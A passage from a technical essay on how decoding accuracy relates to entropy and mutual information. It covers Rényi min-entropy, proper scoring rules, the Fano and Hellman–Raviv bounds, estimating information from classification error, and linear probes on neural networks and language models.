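Chen and colleagues instead compare the best accuracy with the entropy H(p), for two reasons. Both quantities come from the risk in a prediction problem, and both are the best value of a function with two arguments. For entropy, that function is the cross-entropy H(p, q), which is lowest when q = p. For accuracy, it is the accuracy that the best decoder for one condition achieves in another.

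The first reason is sound, but accuracy is the complement of a risk, as Chen and colleagues themselves note, so it is high when Y is easy to predict, whereas entropy is high when Y is hard to predict. Recording an extra informative neuron tends to raise the best accuracy and lower the conditional entropy, but it doesn't change H(Y), which does not depend on the neurons. Under zero-one loss, the counterpart of H(Y) is one minus the base rate.

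Accuracy, like mutual information, rises as the representation improves, but the accuracy gain is the better match because it also starts from zero.

Only the true probabilities minimize the cross-entropy, whereas many different forecasts can tie for the highest accuracy. Because Acc_F limits the decoder to a class, a fair comparison with entropy would also restrict the forecasts, as V-information does.

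None of this affects Chen and colleagues' use of the analogy to motivate a counterpart of the KL divergence for comparing two conditions. That use only requires both quantities to be best scores, even though one is a maximum and the other a minimum.

### Accuracy as a min-entropy

Accuracy also has a more direct connection with entropy. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi generalised Shannon entropy to a family with a parameter α, called the order:

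H_α(Y) = [1/(1 − α)] log Σ p(y)^α.

The entropy at orders 0, 1 and infinity is defined as the limit of this formula. A higher order gives more weight to the most probable values. For the animal in the maze, the entropy is 2 bits at order 0, where it depends only on the number of possible zones. It is 1.75 bits at order 1, which is Shannon entropy, and 1.54 bits at order 2. At order infinity it depends only on the probability of the most probable zone, and the formula becomes −log max p(y), which is 1 bit here. This is called the *min-entropy* because the entropy never rises as the order increases, so order infinity gives the smallest value.

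The information theorist Suguru Arimoto extended the family to conditional entropies. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, give the member of order infinity, which in the notation used here is

H_∞(Y|X) = −log Σ p(x) max p(y|x),

where the maximum is over the values of y. If every decoder is allowed, the best one names the most probable target value for each x, and it is right with probability max p(y|x). The sum is therefore the best accuracy, and

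H_∞(Y|X) = −log Acc.

So accuracy is a transformed entropy. Its negative base-2 logarithm is the conditional min-entropy in bits.

For the fair coin and the report that is right 80 percent of the time, the min-entropy is −log 0.5 = 1 bit before the report and −log 0.8 = 0.322 bits after it. This decrease, or logarithmic gain, is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.678 bits, the same as the multiplicative leakage found earlier.

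The mutual information for the same report is only 0.278 bits. The logarithmic gain is the number of times the report doubles the probability of a correct guess (0.678 doublings is a factor of 1.6), while the mutual information is the average number of binary digits the report saves when encoding the result. Comparing a logarithmic gain from one experiment with a mutual information from another would therefore be a mistake, even though both are in bits.

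For a fixed target, −log Acc ranks representations in exactly the same way as accuracy, only in reverse.

Gottwald and Braun add that Arimoto's version of information is not a reduction in expected loss. Suppose X reveals the result of a fair coin toss half the time and is blank otherwise. When X reveals the result, the mutual information is 1 bit, the accuracy gain is 0.5, and the logarithmic gain is 1 bit. When X is blank, all three are zero. Overall, the mutual information is 0.5 bits and the accuracy gain is 0.25, which are the averages of the two cases. The overall logarithmic gain is log₂(0.75/0.5) = 0.585 bits, which exceeds the average of 0.5 bits because one takes the logarithm after averaging the accuracy. A researcher who wants to divide a score among trials, or among sessions with the same mix of target values, should use the plain accuracy gain or the mutual information.

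A family of loss functions connects Shannon's conditional entropy to accuracy. Mazuelas, Shen and Pérez (2020), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification*, describe the α-loss, which charges

β (1 − q(y)^(1/β)), where β = α/(α − 1).

As α approaches 1, this loss becomes log loss, in nats. As α goes to infinity, it becomes 1 − q(y), the probability of answering wrongly when guessing at random from q. For each α in between, the lowest expected loss is an increasing function of Arimoto's conditional entropy of order α. Conditional entropy and error are therefore points on one continuous scale, and as α increases, the probabilities of all values except the most likely one matter less and less.

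### Strict propriety

A loss function is *proper* if stating the true probabilities always gives the lowest expected loss, and *strictly proper* if no other forecast does equally well. By Gibbs' inequality, log loss is strictly proper. Zero-one loss applies to a single named value, but one can use it to score a forecast by assuming that the forecaster names the most probable value. In that form it is proper but not strictly proper, as four forecasts for the animal in the maze illustrate:

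| Forecast for A, B, C and D (percent) | Expected log loss (bits) | Expected zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 25, 12.5, 12.5 (true) | 1.750 | 0.50 |
| 40, 20, 20, 20 | 1.822 | 0.50 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 3.344 | 0.50 |
| 30, 40, 15, 15 | 1.883 | 0.75 |

The first three forecasts all favour A, so they have the same zero-one loss, although the third is far too confident. On the coin graph, all forecasts that favour heads share one line under zero-one loss, so swapping one for another doesn't change the expected loss. Under log loss, each forecast has its own line.

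The fourth forecast is fairly close to the truth, and its log loss is much lower than the overconfident forecast's. But it gives the highest probability to the wrong zone, so its top guess is wrong 75 percent of the time.

Replacing zero-one loss with 1 − q(y), the limit of the α-losses, makes matters worse, because that loss isn't even proper. A forecaster can lower the expected loss by exaggerating. The expected loss is 0.656 for the true forecast, 0.510 for the overconfident forecast, and 0.5 for complete certainty in A. The α-losses between the two ends of the family have the same fault to a lesser degree. At α = 2, for instance, the best forecast is proportional to the squares of the true probabilities, so a forecaster minimizes the expected loss by stating 73 percent for A when the true probability is 50 percent.

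Log loss has an advantage for training a decoder because it is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities minimize its expected value. A decoder that reaches the lowest possible expected log loss therefore also has the lowest possible error rate if it picks the value it rates most probable. But a decoder can have the lowest possible error rate and still give badly wrong probabilities. When the decoder can produce only a restricted class of forecasts, minimizing log loss may not minimize error.

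### What makes log loss special

Like log loss, the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used, is strictly proper. It sums the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, counting the value that occurred as 1 and every other value as 0.

Log loss is distinctive in also being *local*, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the value that occurred. Suppose the animal is in zone A. One forecaster gave 50 percent to A and 50 percent to B, and another gave 50 percent to A and divided the rest equally among B, C and D. Both have a log loss of 1 bit. Their Brier scores are 0.5 and 0.333, because the Brier score also depends on how they spread their probability over the zones where the animal wasn't, and it penalises the first forecaster more for putting the rest on a single zone.

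Chodrow states the theorem that log loss is the only loss that is both proper and local, up to scaling and an added constant. To prove this for a smooth loss, we can write the loss as ψ(q(y)), where q(y) is the probability forecast for the observed value y. For the true probabilities p to be the best forecast, moving a little probability from one value to another must leave the expected loss unchanged to first order, so p(y)ψ′(p(y)) must be the same for every y. If there are at least three values, any two of them can have almost any pair of probabilities, so pψ′(p) must be a constant. ψ must therefore be a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant.

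The argument fails for a binary target, because the probability of one value determines the probability of the other. Every loss is then local, including the Brier score, so locality is no reason to prefer log loss.

Locality leads to the logarithm, which has the practical advantage that losses add when a forecaster predicts in stages. The forecaster can first predict whether the animal is in A and then, if it is not, which of the other zones it is in. The probability of a zone is the product of the probabilities at each stage, so its log loss is the sum of the losses. The average loss is 1 bit at the first stage and 1.5 bits at the second, which is needed only half the time. The total is therefore 1.75 bits, the same as for predicting the zone directly. This additivity gives the chain rule for targets, which accuracy gain does not obey.

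The losses also add up over repeated predictions. Chodrow imagines a very large deck of cards from which someone has secretly removed the black suits. A person who expects the four suits equally often has a loss of 2 bits per card, 1 bit more than someone who knows about the removal. After 100 cards the excess is 100 bits, so the first person gave the observed sequence about 10^(−30) times the probability that the second did. Counting wrong guesses would reveal the mistaken belief much less clearly, because someone who always names hearts is right half the time in this deck, whichever of the two beliefs they hold.

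### When to prefer zero-one loss

The best loss function matches what the user stands to lose. Grünwald and Dawid name two problems for which log loss is clearly appropriate, coding and Kelly gambling. A Kelly gambler divides all their money among the possible outcomes in every round. If a bookmaker pays four times the stake on the correct zone, the gambler's money is multiplied by 4q(y), where q(y) is the share they put on the zone that occurs. The base-2 logarithm of this factor is 2 minus the log loss in bits.

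Betting in proportion to the true probabilities therefore gives an average growth of 0.25 bits, or about 19 percent, per round. If the gambler could also see the neuron that fires in zone A, its 1 bit of mutual information would double the growth factor in every round. Someone who bets everything on A, the guess that minimizes expected zero-one loss, loses all their money the first time the animal is elsewhere.

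Zero-one loss is the right score when a system has to act on one answer and all mistakes are equally bad. For example, someone who is paralysed might use a device that reads their brain activity and types the letter it decodes. The user wants as few wrong letters as possible and never sees the probabilities. Choosing such a device by log loss could mean choosing a worse one, just as the fourth forecast in the table has a lower log loss than the third but makes 50 percent more mistakes.

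Mazuelas and colleagues similarly consider zero-one loss appropriate for methods that assign labels directly, such as support vector machines, and log loss appropriate for methods that estimate probabilities. A plain support vector machine, like the one in the marmoset study, gives no probabilities, so log loss cannot be applied to it. Zero-one loss also never exceeds 1, whereas log loss becomes infinite if even one outcome occurs that the forecaster gave a probability of zero.

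If some mistakes are worse than others, neither zero-one loss nor log loss is right. Suppose that missing an epileptic seizure is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and that a seizure has a probability of 0.2. Staying silent minimises expected zero-one loss. But if a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, silence has an expected loss of 10 × 0.2 = 2, against 0.8 for sounding the alarm. The alarm is better whenever the probability exceeds 1/11. A recording that lowered the probability from 0.2 to 0.05 would therefore change the decision, but it would not change the prediction that minimises zero-one loss, since "no seizure" is the likelier outcome in both cases.

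The generalised entropy for this problem is also tent-shaped, but its peak is at 1/11 instead of 1/2. Researchers who publish a measurement of a representation often don't know what decisions other people will base on it, so they don't know where the peak should be. This is a good reason to report log loss alongside accuracy, because Shannon entropy curves everywhere and is therefore sensitive to changes in the probabilities wherever a later user's threshold lies.

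## What accuracy reveals about conditional entropy, and where they disagree

If the decoder can be any function, the best accuracy limits how large or small the conditional entropy can be, but it rarely determines its exact value. Write e for the lowest error rate, 1 − Acc, and h(e) for the entropy of an event with probability e:

h(e) = −e log e − (1 − e) log(1 − e).

### Fano's inequality

In 1952 the information theorist Robert Fano found the largest conditional entropy that is possible at a given error rate. For a target with k values,

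H(Y|X) ≤ h(e) + e log(k − 1).

To prove this, start with a single value x of the representation, and let e(x) be the probability that the best guess is wrong when X = x. We can learn Y in two stages. The first stage reveals whether the guess is right, which has an entropy of h(e(x)). If the guess is wrong, a second stage reveals which of the other k − 1 values is correct. The entropy of that stage is at most log(k − 1), which it reaches when the other values are equally likely, and we need it only with probability e(x). Therefore

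H(Y|X = x) ≤ h(e(x)) + e(x) log(k − 1).

Averaging both sides over x turns the left side into H(Y|X) and the last term into e log(k − 1). Since h is concave, the average of h(e(x)) is at most h(e), which completes the proof.

Sason and Verdú give the condition for equality. The guess must be equally reliable for every x, and whenever it is wrong, all the other values must be equally likely. Suppose a report names one of ten values, is right 80 percent of the time, and otherwise names one of the nine wrong values at random. If the ten values are equally common, the remaining entropy is 0.722 + 0.2 × log 9 = 1.356 bits, the maximum at this accuracy.

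Fano's bound holds for any classifier, because its proof does not require the guess to be the best one. *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error from Joint Distribution* (Hu and Xing, 2013) confirms this for binary targets. The true accuracy of any decoder, however poor, therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, H(Y) − h(e) − e log(k − 1).

This minimum can be useless when the target values are not equally common. For the animal that spends 50, 25, 12.5 and 12.5 percent of its time in four zones, always guessing zone A has an error rate of 0.5, so Fano's inequality limits the conditional entropy to 1 + 0.5 × log 3 = 1.79 bits. But the entropy of the location is only 1.75 bits, so the guaranteed mutual information is −0.04 bits. The limit is too high because it allows for the other three zones being equally likely, and they aren't. *Sharp Bounds on Arimoto's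 Conditional Rényi Entropies Between Two Distinct Orders* (Sakai and Iwata, 2017) cites a generalisation by Siu-Wai Ho and Sergio Verdú that uses the target's distribution instead of just the number of values.

### The reverse bounds

There is also a smallest conditional entropy for each error rate. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, proved that the error is at most half the conditional entropy in bits:

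e ≤ H(Y|X)/2.

Several others had found the same or a stronger result in the 1960s.

For a binary target, let p be the probability of one of its values after seeing x. The error of the best guess, plotted against p, is the triangle from the earlier coin graph, which rises from 0 at p = 0 to 0.5 at p = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at p = 1. Half the entropy in bits, h(p)/2, is a concave curve that meets the triangle at these three points, so it is never below the triangle's straight sides. Averaging over x shows that the error of the best guess is at most half the conditional entropy.

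Hellman and Raviv extend this to more values by induction. Suppose the bound holds for k values, and take a distribution over k + 1 values. Let a be the largest probability and b any other. If we merge these two values, we have k values, the likeliest of which has probability a + b, so by assumption

1 − a − b ≤ ½ H(merged).

Splitting the merged value again increases the entropy by (a + b) h(b/(a + b)). By the binary case, b is at most half of this increase. Adding b to the left side of the bound for k values, and half of the increase to the right side, gives 1 − a ≤ H/2, which is the bound for k + 1 values.

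A tighter bound exists when the error rate exceeds 0.5. If the best guess has a probability of 0.3, no other value can have more than 0.3, so at least four values must be possible. The entropy is then lowest when three values have a probability of 0.3 and a fourth has 0.1. In general, the entropy is lowest when as many values as possible tie with the best guess. If j values tie and no others are possible, the error rate is 1 − 1/j and the entropy is log j.

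Mixing ties of different sizes gives the lowest average entropy for the error rates in between. V. A. Kovalevsky's bound, from 1965, therefore consists of straight lines that join the points for exact ties. When e is between 1 − 1/j and 1 − 1/(j + 1),

H(Y|X) ≥ log j + j(j + 1) log[(j + 1)/j] × (e − 1 + 1/j).

For j = 1, this is Hellman and Raviv's bound, H(Y|X) ≥ 2e. At an error rate of 0.7, the remaining entropy is at least 1.4 bits by their bound and at least 1.751 bits by Kovalevsky's. A representation reaches the 1.751-bit limit if it narrows the target to three equally likely values 60 percent of the time and to four equally likely values the rest of the time.

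Unlike Fano's inequality, these bounds require the best decoder, since a poor one can be wrong every time even when its input determines the target.

### The range of information at a given accuracy

In *Relations Between Entropy and Error Probability*, Feder and Merhav (1994) combined Fano's bound with the reverse bound and showed that neither can be improved without knowing more than the error rate and the number of target values. Subtracting the two bounds from H(Y) gives the range of mutual information compatible with each accuracy.

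For a binary target with equally likely values and an accuracy of 0.8, the conditional entropy is between 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and h(0.2) = 0.722 bits, so the mutual information is between 0.278 and 0.6 bits. For a target with ten equally likely values and the same accuracy, the conditional entropy is between 0.4 and 1.356 bits, compared with a target entropy of 3.322 bits.

| Best accuracy | Information about a fair binary target (bits) | Information about ten equally likely values (bits) |
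|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | not possible | 0 |
| 0.3 | not possible | 0.22 to 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.74 to 2.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.278 to 0.600 | 1.97 to 2.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.531 to 0.800 | 2.54 to 3.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.32 |

The highest and lowest possible accuracies each fix the conditional entropy at a single value. An accuracy of 1 means that X determines Y, and when the k target values are equally common, an accuracy of 1/k means that X and Y are independent. So chance-level accuracy proves that the representation has no information about a balanced target, but only if it is the accuracy of the best possible decoder, which is hard to know.

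This inference fails when the target is unbalanced, as in the earlier examples of zero gain, and the missed information can be large. If Y is 1 with probability 0.8, a representation might establish that Y is 1 in 60 percent of cases and leave the two values equally likely in the rest. Its best accuracy is 0.8, the same as always guessing 1, but it has 0.322 bits of information about Y, almost half of Y's entropy.

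The range is narrower if the representation has only two possible values, like a neuron that either fires or stays silent. Hu and Xing derive the exact limit for this case. For a fair binary target Y and an accuracy of 0.8, such a neuron can carry at most 0.396 bits about Y, compared with 0.6 bits for a representation with more possible values. It reaches this limit if all its errors are of one kind, for example if it always fires when Y is 1 but also fires 40 percent of the time when Y is 0.

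### A reversed ranking

Because the ranges for different accuracies overlap, a less accurate representation can be more informative. Two kinds of report on a fair coin toss from earlier examples show this. A *noisy report* always names a side and is wrong with probability 0.2. An *intermittent report* gives the result half the time and is blank otherwise.

| | Noisy report | Intermittent report |
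|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Error, e | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Conditional entropy (bits) | 0.722 | 0.500 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.278 | 0.500 |

The noisy report's conditional entropy is exactly h(0.2), which is Fano's bound. It leaves as much uncertainty as its accuracy allows, because every guess is equally likely to be wrong. The intermittent report is on Hellman and Raviv's bound, with a conditional entropy of exactly twice its error rate. The user guesses wrong only when the report is blank, and knows when that is.

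The difference in accuracy can be much larger than this. An intermittent report that reveals the result with probability r has an accuracy of (1 + r)/2 and carries r bits of information. At r = 0.3, its accuracy is only 0.65, but it is more informative than the noisy report.

Someone who has to name the result of every toss, and who considers all mistakes equally bad, should choose the noisy report because it leads to 5 fewer mistakes in every 100 tosses.

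A Kelly gambler should choose the intermittent report. If a bookmaker pays twice the stake on the correct side, the gambler doubles their money whenever the report reveals the result and otherwise keeps the same amount, so the money typically grows 32-fold in ten rounds. With the noisy report, it typically grows about 7-fold.

The intermittent report is also better for a user who can decline to answer for a small enough penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining. With the intermittent report, the user can decline whenever it is blank, for an average penalty of c/2. With the noisy report, the average penalty is 0.2 or c, whichever is lower. The intermittent report therefore has the lower average penalty whenever c is below 0.4. A screening system that can pass difficult cases to a doctor might fit this description.

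Hellman and Raviv show that conditional entropy sets a tighter bound on error when a decoder can decline to answer. If the decoder answers a binary question only when it is at least 90 percent sure, its probability of answering wrongly is at most 0.213 times the conditional entropy, compared with 0.5 times if it must always answer.

Finally, a user may be able to get several independent reports of the same toss before answering. With two noisy reports the error rate is still 0.2, but with two intermittent reports it falls to 0.125, because the user has to guess only when both are blank. With three reports, the error rate is 0.104 if they are noisy and 0.0625 if they are intermittent.

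But mutual information from a single reading doesn't always identify the better choice for this user either. An intermittent report that reveals the result only a quarter of the time has an accuracy of 0.625 and 0.25 bits of information, so it is worse than the noisy report by both measures. Yet each extra reading multiplies its error rate by 0.75, while each extra noisy reading multiplies the error rate by about 0.8 in the long run. With enough readings, the intermittent report gives fewer errors. The long-run rate depends on a third quantity, the Chernoff information. Sason and Verdú cite a proof that error and conditional entropy both fall at this rate, so the two measures would agree on the better report if they were calculated for a large set of readings instead of a single one.

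### Estimating mutual information from classification error

Researchers often have a classifier's error rate but want the mutual information between the representation and the class, which is hard to estimate directly when the representation has many dimensions. Fano's inequality gives only a lower bound. Another common method calculates the mutual information between the decoder's answer and the true class from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the decoder gave each answer for each class. With enough data, this is also a lower bound, because the decoder's answer is computed from the representation and can't contain more information about the class than the representation does.

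The underestimate can be large enough to change a ranking. If a decoder fills in each blank in the intermittent report by tossing a second coin, its answers contain only 0.189 bits of information about the result, less than the 0.278 bits from the noisy report. If it answers "heads" for every blank, the answers contain 0.311 bits. The intermittent report contains 0.5 bits in both cases. The answers contain less because they don't show which of them were guesses.

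Both methods also have a ceiling of log k. This matters when the k classes are only a sample of the stimuli of interest. In a brain-imaging study, for example, the classes might be 20 photographs, while the question is how much information brain activity carries about photographs in general. Zheng and Benjamini (2016), in *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error*, propose an estimator for this case that has no ceiling.

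The experimenter draws k stimuli at random from the whole range of possible stimuli, presents each one many times, and trains a classifier to tell from the response which of the k it was. Zheng and Benjamini study the error rate of the best classifier, averaged over all the sets of k stimuli that could have been drawn. They prove that, under certain conditions, this average error approaches

π_k(√(2I)), where π_k(c) = 1 − ∫ φ(z − c) Φ(z)^(k−1) dz.

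Here I is the mutual information between stimulus and response in nats, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The formula describes a classifier that gives each of the k stimuli a score and chooses the stimulus with the highest one. The scores are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and their mean is c for the correct stimulus and 0 for the others. The probability that the classifier chooses wrongly is π_k(c).

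The scores come from the log likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the response is under a given stimulus than on average. If the response has many dimensions and each contributes a little, this log ratio is a sum of many small terms, so it is approximately normal, with some variance σ². For an unrelated stimulus, the likelihood ratio itself must average 1, so its logarithm, being normal, has mean −σ²/2. For the correct stimulus, the logarithm has mean +σ²/2. That mean is, by definition, the mutual information I, so σ² = 2I. The two means differ by σ², and dividing this difference by the standard deviation, σ, gives c = √(2I).

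To estimate I, one measures the error rate, finds the c that would produce it, and calculates c²/2. With two stimuli, accuracy is Φ(√I), so an accuracy of 0.8 gives I = 0.708 nats, or 1.02 bits. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of only 0.278 bits. The estimate can exceed 1 bit because it measures information about which stimulus was drawn from all those the experimenter might have drawn, not just which of the two it was.

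The argument needs three strong assumptions:

- The information has to be spread thinly over many dimensions. Recording many neurons is not enough, since their activity might vary along only a few directions.
- The stimuli must be random draws. Zheng and Benjamini note that this would make no sense for three species of iris.
- The classifier must come close to the best possible accuracy.

In the main simulation, stimuli with ten features drove ten binary response units, and the classifier had to distinguish 20 stimuli. The true information ranged from 0 to 4 nats. Estimates from Fano's inequality and from the confusion matrix levelled off near log 20 (3.0 nats), as did a nonparametric estimate that didn't use a classifier. The new estimator stayed close to the true value over most of the range but was too high at the top. An estimator given the correct form of the model was more accurate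 still, coming within 2 percent of the true value 90 percent of the time.

With three features and a true value of 0.8 nats, the simplest nonparametric estimator performed best and the new one did poorly. But with 50 features, the nonparametric methods were extremely biased.

Zheng and Benjamini suggest checking the estimate on real data by repeating it with subsets of the classes and seeing whether it drifts as k changes. This check is sensible but not decisive, because the estimator was biased for both small and large k even in one of their own ten-feature simulations. The simulations also favoured the method by using a classifier suited to the data. With a poor classifier the estimate will tend to be too low, and with low-dimensional data it may be too high or too low, so unlike Fano's it isn't a guaranteed minimum.

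More recent methods estimate mutual information without using classification error. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) trains a neural network to score how well two observations go together, and adds internal checks that can detect when the network is inadequate. One of its tests uses pairs of digit images that share only the digit shown, so their mutual information is known to be log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. On a standard set of 40 simpler problems, the method was at least as accurate as an established neural estimator and also provided confidence intervals.

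### Accuracy and mutual information as criteria for probes

The two measures often agree in practice. *Distributed Fading Memory for Stimulus Properties in the Primary Visual Cortex* reports identical results when mutual information replaces the percentage of correct classifications. However, that mutual information was between the stimulus and the decoder's output, so any information the decoder had discarded could not affect the comparison.

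Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, compared accuracy with estimated mutual information on a 24-layer speech model. They predicted which of 76 words a short recording contained, either with a linear probe on one layer or by also training all the later layers. They estimated mutual information as H(Y) minus the average log loss. Training the later layers always gave a higher estimate than the linear probe, but it gave slightly lower accuracy in the early layers. They conclude that accuracy is a good but inexact proxy for mutual information. The procedure may have contributed to the disagreement, since they chose when to stop training by estimated mutual information rather than accuracy.

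They also prove bounds that link a probe's accuracy to its estimated information. When a probe's top answer is wrong, it must have given the true answer a probability below 1/2, so each error adds more than 1 bit of loss. For a fair binary target and an accuracy of 0.8, the estimate must therefore be below 0.8 bits. Hellman and Raviv's limit is 0.6 bits, because their bound counts 2 bits per error. The two results are consistent because Hellman and Raviv assume the best possible decoder. If that decoder is wrong half the time in some set of cases, it must also be unsure when it is right in those cases, which adds more loss. An imperfect probe might give the true answer a probability of 0.49 in a fifth of cases and be correctly certain in the rest. Its average loss would then be only about 0.2 bits.

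The measures can disagree much more when researchers compare different targets. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives an example with two targets, one that is always 0 and one that equals X half the time and is 0 otherwise. A probe predicts the first target perfectly, though that target shares no information with X. The probe often fails on the second, which shares 1.66 bits with X according to the paper. That figure is correct if X takes the integers 1 to 10 with equal probability, but the paper lets X vary continuously from 0 to 10, which would make the shared information infinite.

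Subtracting the base rate doesn't solve this problem. In the version with ten values, the best accuracy for the informative target is 0.5, since for each X the target is equally likely to be X or 0. Its base rate is also 0.5, because it is 0 half the time. The accuracy gain is therefore zero for both targets, even though the informative one shares half of X's entropy.

Log loss also makes it easier to probe for a target with many parts. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) estimates how much uncertainty a representation leaves about which objects are present in a scene. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of objects, so a single classifier for all of them would need far too much data. The paper instead trains a separate probe for each object, gives it the correct answers for the earlier objects, and adds up the probes' cross-entropy losses. By the chain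 rule, the total estimates the conditional entropy of the whole combination. Adding up the probes' error rates would not give the error rate for the combination, because a scene with two mistakes would count twice.

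## How the choice of decoders changes the measure

A layer of a neural network computes its activations from those of the previous layer, so it cannot add Shannon information about a target. Yet linear probes often become more accurate from one layer to the next. This is possible because mutual information places no limit on the computation a decoder can perform, whereas a linear probe cannot perform the layer's computation itself.

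### The data processing inequality

Let t be any function, such as a layer, that turns a representation X into a new one, t(X). Someone who knows X can work out t(X), so the two together have no more information about Y than X alone. The chain rule then gives

I(X;Y) = I(t(X);Y) + I(X;Y|t(X)).

The last term is the information that t discards. It is never negative, so

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

This is the *data processing inequality*. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) gives the same identity for noisy processing, provided the result depends on Y only through X.

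Accuracy follows the same rule if the decoder can be any function, because processing a representation or adding noise to it never lowers the Bayes risk. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) proves this for every loss function with a finite number of actions.

The inequality limits how high a probe can score. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. The studies' true effects varied by an amount that the model had to infer, and Garg probed the activations for a quantity that depends on it, the total precision of the studies. When the data changed to a type that was absent from training, the probes' R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The R² of the best possible prediction from the model's entire input, which no function of the activations can beat, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. Garg also calculated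 a baseline R² for predicting the target from the studies' stated variances alone. The probes covered 78 percent of the range between the baseline and the best possible R² before the change and 82 percent after it, which shows that the data had become less informative while the representation was no worse.

For language models, the inequality is often an equality. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a standard transformer almost surely has different activations for different prompts, assuming smooth activation functions and random initial weights. The proof also covers training by gradient descent. The paper reports no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models, and it gives an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from a layer's activations.

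Suppose the target Y depends only on the prompt, such as whether the prompt is grammatical. A layer's full activations determine the prompt and therefore Y, so the mutual information between the activations and Y is H(Y) at every layer, and the best accuracy of an unrestricted decoder is 1. Because both numbers are the same at every layer, they can't be used to find where in the model Y becomes easy to decode.

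Xu and colleagues had the same problem with videos of moving digits. When the digits moved deterministically, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so they could not use it to work out the order of the frames. They could work out the order using forecasts from one kind of neural network, at least for frames fewer than nine steps apart, because the network predicted nearby frames better than distant ones.

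The inequality applies to a layer as a whole, but many probes read the activations at a single word. Transformers copy information between positions, so one position can gain Shannon information with depth. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), linear probes predicted how many more tokens (words or pieces of words) the model Qwen3-4B would write. Their error was high in the early layers, fell through the middle ones, and levelled off at about 80 tokens in the upper third. Before the first layer, each position contains only its own token, so part of the improvement must come from information that arrived from other positions. Part may also come from information that changed into a form a linear probe can use, but the error alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

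### When processing can raise accuracy

Suppose the decoders for X form a class F, and those for t(X) form a class G. A decoder g applied to t(X) makes the same guesses as the composite decoder g(t(x)) applied to X. If F contains every such composite, van Rooyen's result for degraded observations implies that

Acc_G(t(X);Y) ≤ Acc_F(X;Y).

The condition that F contains these composites is also necessary for the inequality to hold for every target. Suppose X has finitely many values, each with positive probability, and F lacks some composite g(t(x)). If the target is Y = g(t(X)), then g has an accuracy of 1 on t(X), but every decoder in F is wrong for at least one value of X, so the best accuracy in F is below 1. The earlier condition for adding features is the special case in which t deletes some of the features.

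A linear decoder with an intercept compares w·x + b, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, with zero. If a linear map t(x) = Mx + c first transforms the activations, the decoder compares w·(Mx + c) + b with zero, which is still a weighted sum of the original activations plus a constant. A linear map therefore cannot raise the best linear accuracy. An invertible linear map leaves it unchanged, because its inverse is also linear.

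Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, note that shifting or rotating the activations does not change a linear decoder's accuracy, even when the fitting procedure penalises large weights. Stretching them can change the accuracy under such a penalty, because a decoder needs smaller weights to read a stretched activation.

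Nonlinear maps can break the condition. For the neuron that fires 0, 1 or 2 spikes, a decoder with one cut can tell whether the count is 1 with an accuracy of at most 2/3. Replacing the count x with its distance from 1, |x − 1|, turns 0, 1 and 2 into 1, 0 and 1, so a single cut at 0.5 is always right. The mutual information is 0.918 bits both before and after. Accuracy rises because one cut on the distance is equivalent to two cuts on the count, and the class contains no decoder with two cuts.

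A nonlinear map can also make a target harder to decode without losing any information. Mutual information with the target is the same for any two representations related by an invertible function. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues point out in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* that it is therefore as high for a tangled representation as for one in which a flat boundary separates the classes, even if the user has only logistic regression.

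The inequality always holds under some restrictions on decoders. Van Rooyen shows that these include any restriction on how the guess depends on the true state of the world, rather than on how the decoder computes the guess from X. Suppose a lender has to predict whether applicants will repay, and fairness requires the guesses to have the same distribution in two groups among applicants who would repay, and likewise among those who would default. If the lender processes X and then applies a fair rule to the result, the two steps together form a rule that can be applied directly to X. This combined rule makes the same guesses, so it is also fair. The lender can therefore never do better by processing the data first.

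The restriction can still change which data are better. Suppose the two groups are the same size, repayment is as common as default in each, and the lender cannot see who belongs to which group. One report on the applicants is wrong 10 percent of the time in both groups. Another is always right for one group and wrong 20 percent of the time for the other. Without the fairness rule, both reports allow an accuracy of 0.9. With it, the second report allows only 0.5, because the only fair rules ignore that report.

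Requiring a decoder to be linear limits its computation, and van Rooyen leaves such limits to later work. Under these limits, one has to check the composites for each map.

*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) provides a case where this matters. A motion diffusion model generates a moving human figure by starting from noise and removing it in steps. At each step it also estimates the finished motion, largely by applying a fixed linear map to its last layer. A fifth of the way through, a linear probe on the best layer predicted the finished figure's balance with an R² of 0.838, compared with 0.723 for a linear probe on the estimate. A gap in this direction is unsurprising, because a linear map cannot raise the score of linear probes and can easily lower it. The gap therefore need not mean that the layer contains knowledge that the model's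 output leaves out.

Ghorbani then tuned more flexible readouts for both, and gave the estimate's readouts physical quantities computed from it, such as the balance of the estimated figure. The estimate now scored 0.889 and the layer 0.863, and a readout of both together did no better than the estimate alone. So for balance, the layer's advantage came from the format of its information. The one clear exception among the targets was how fast jumping figures fall, where the layers added about 0.08 to the R² early in the process.

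### V-entropy and V-information

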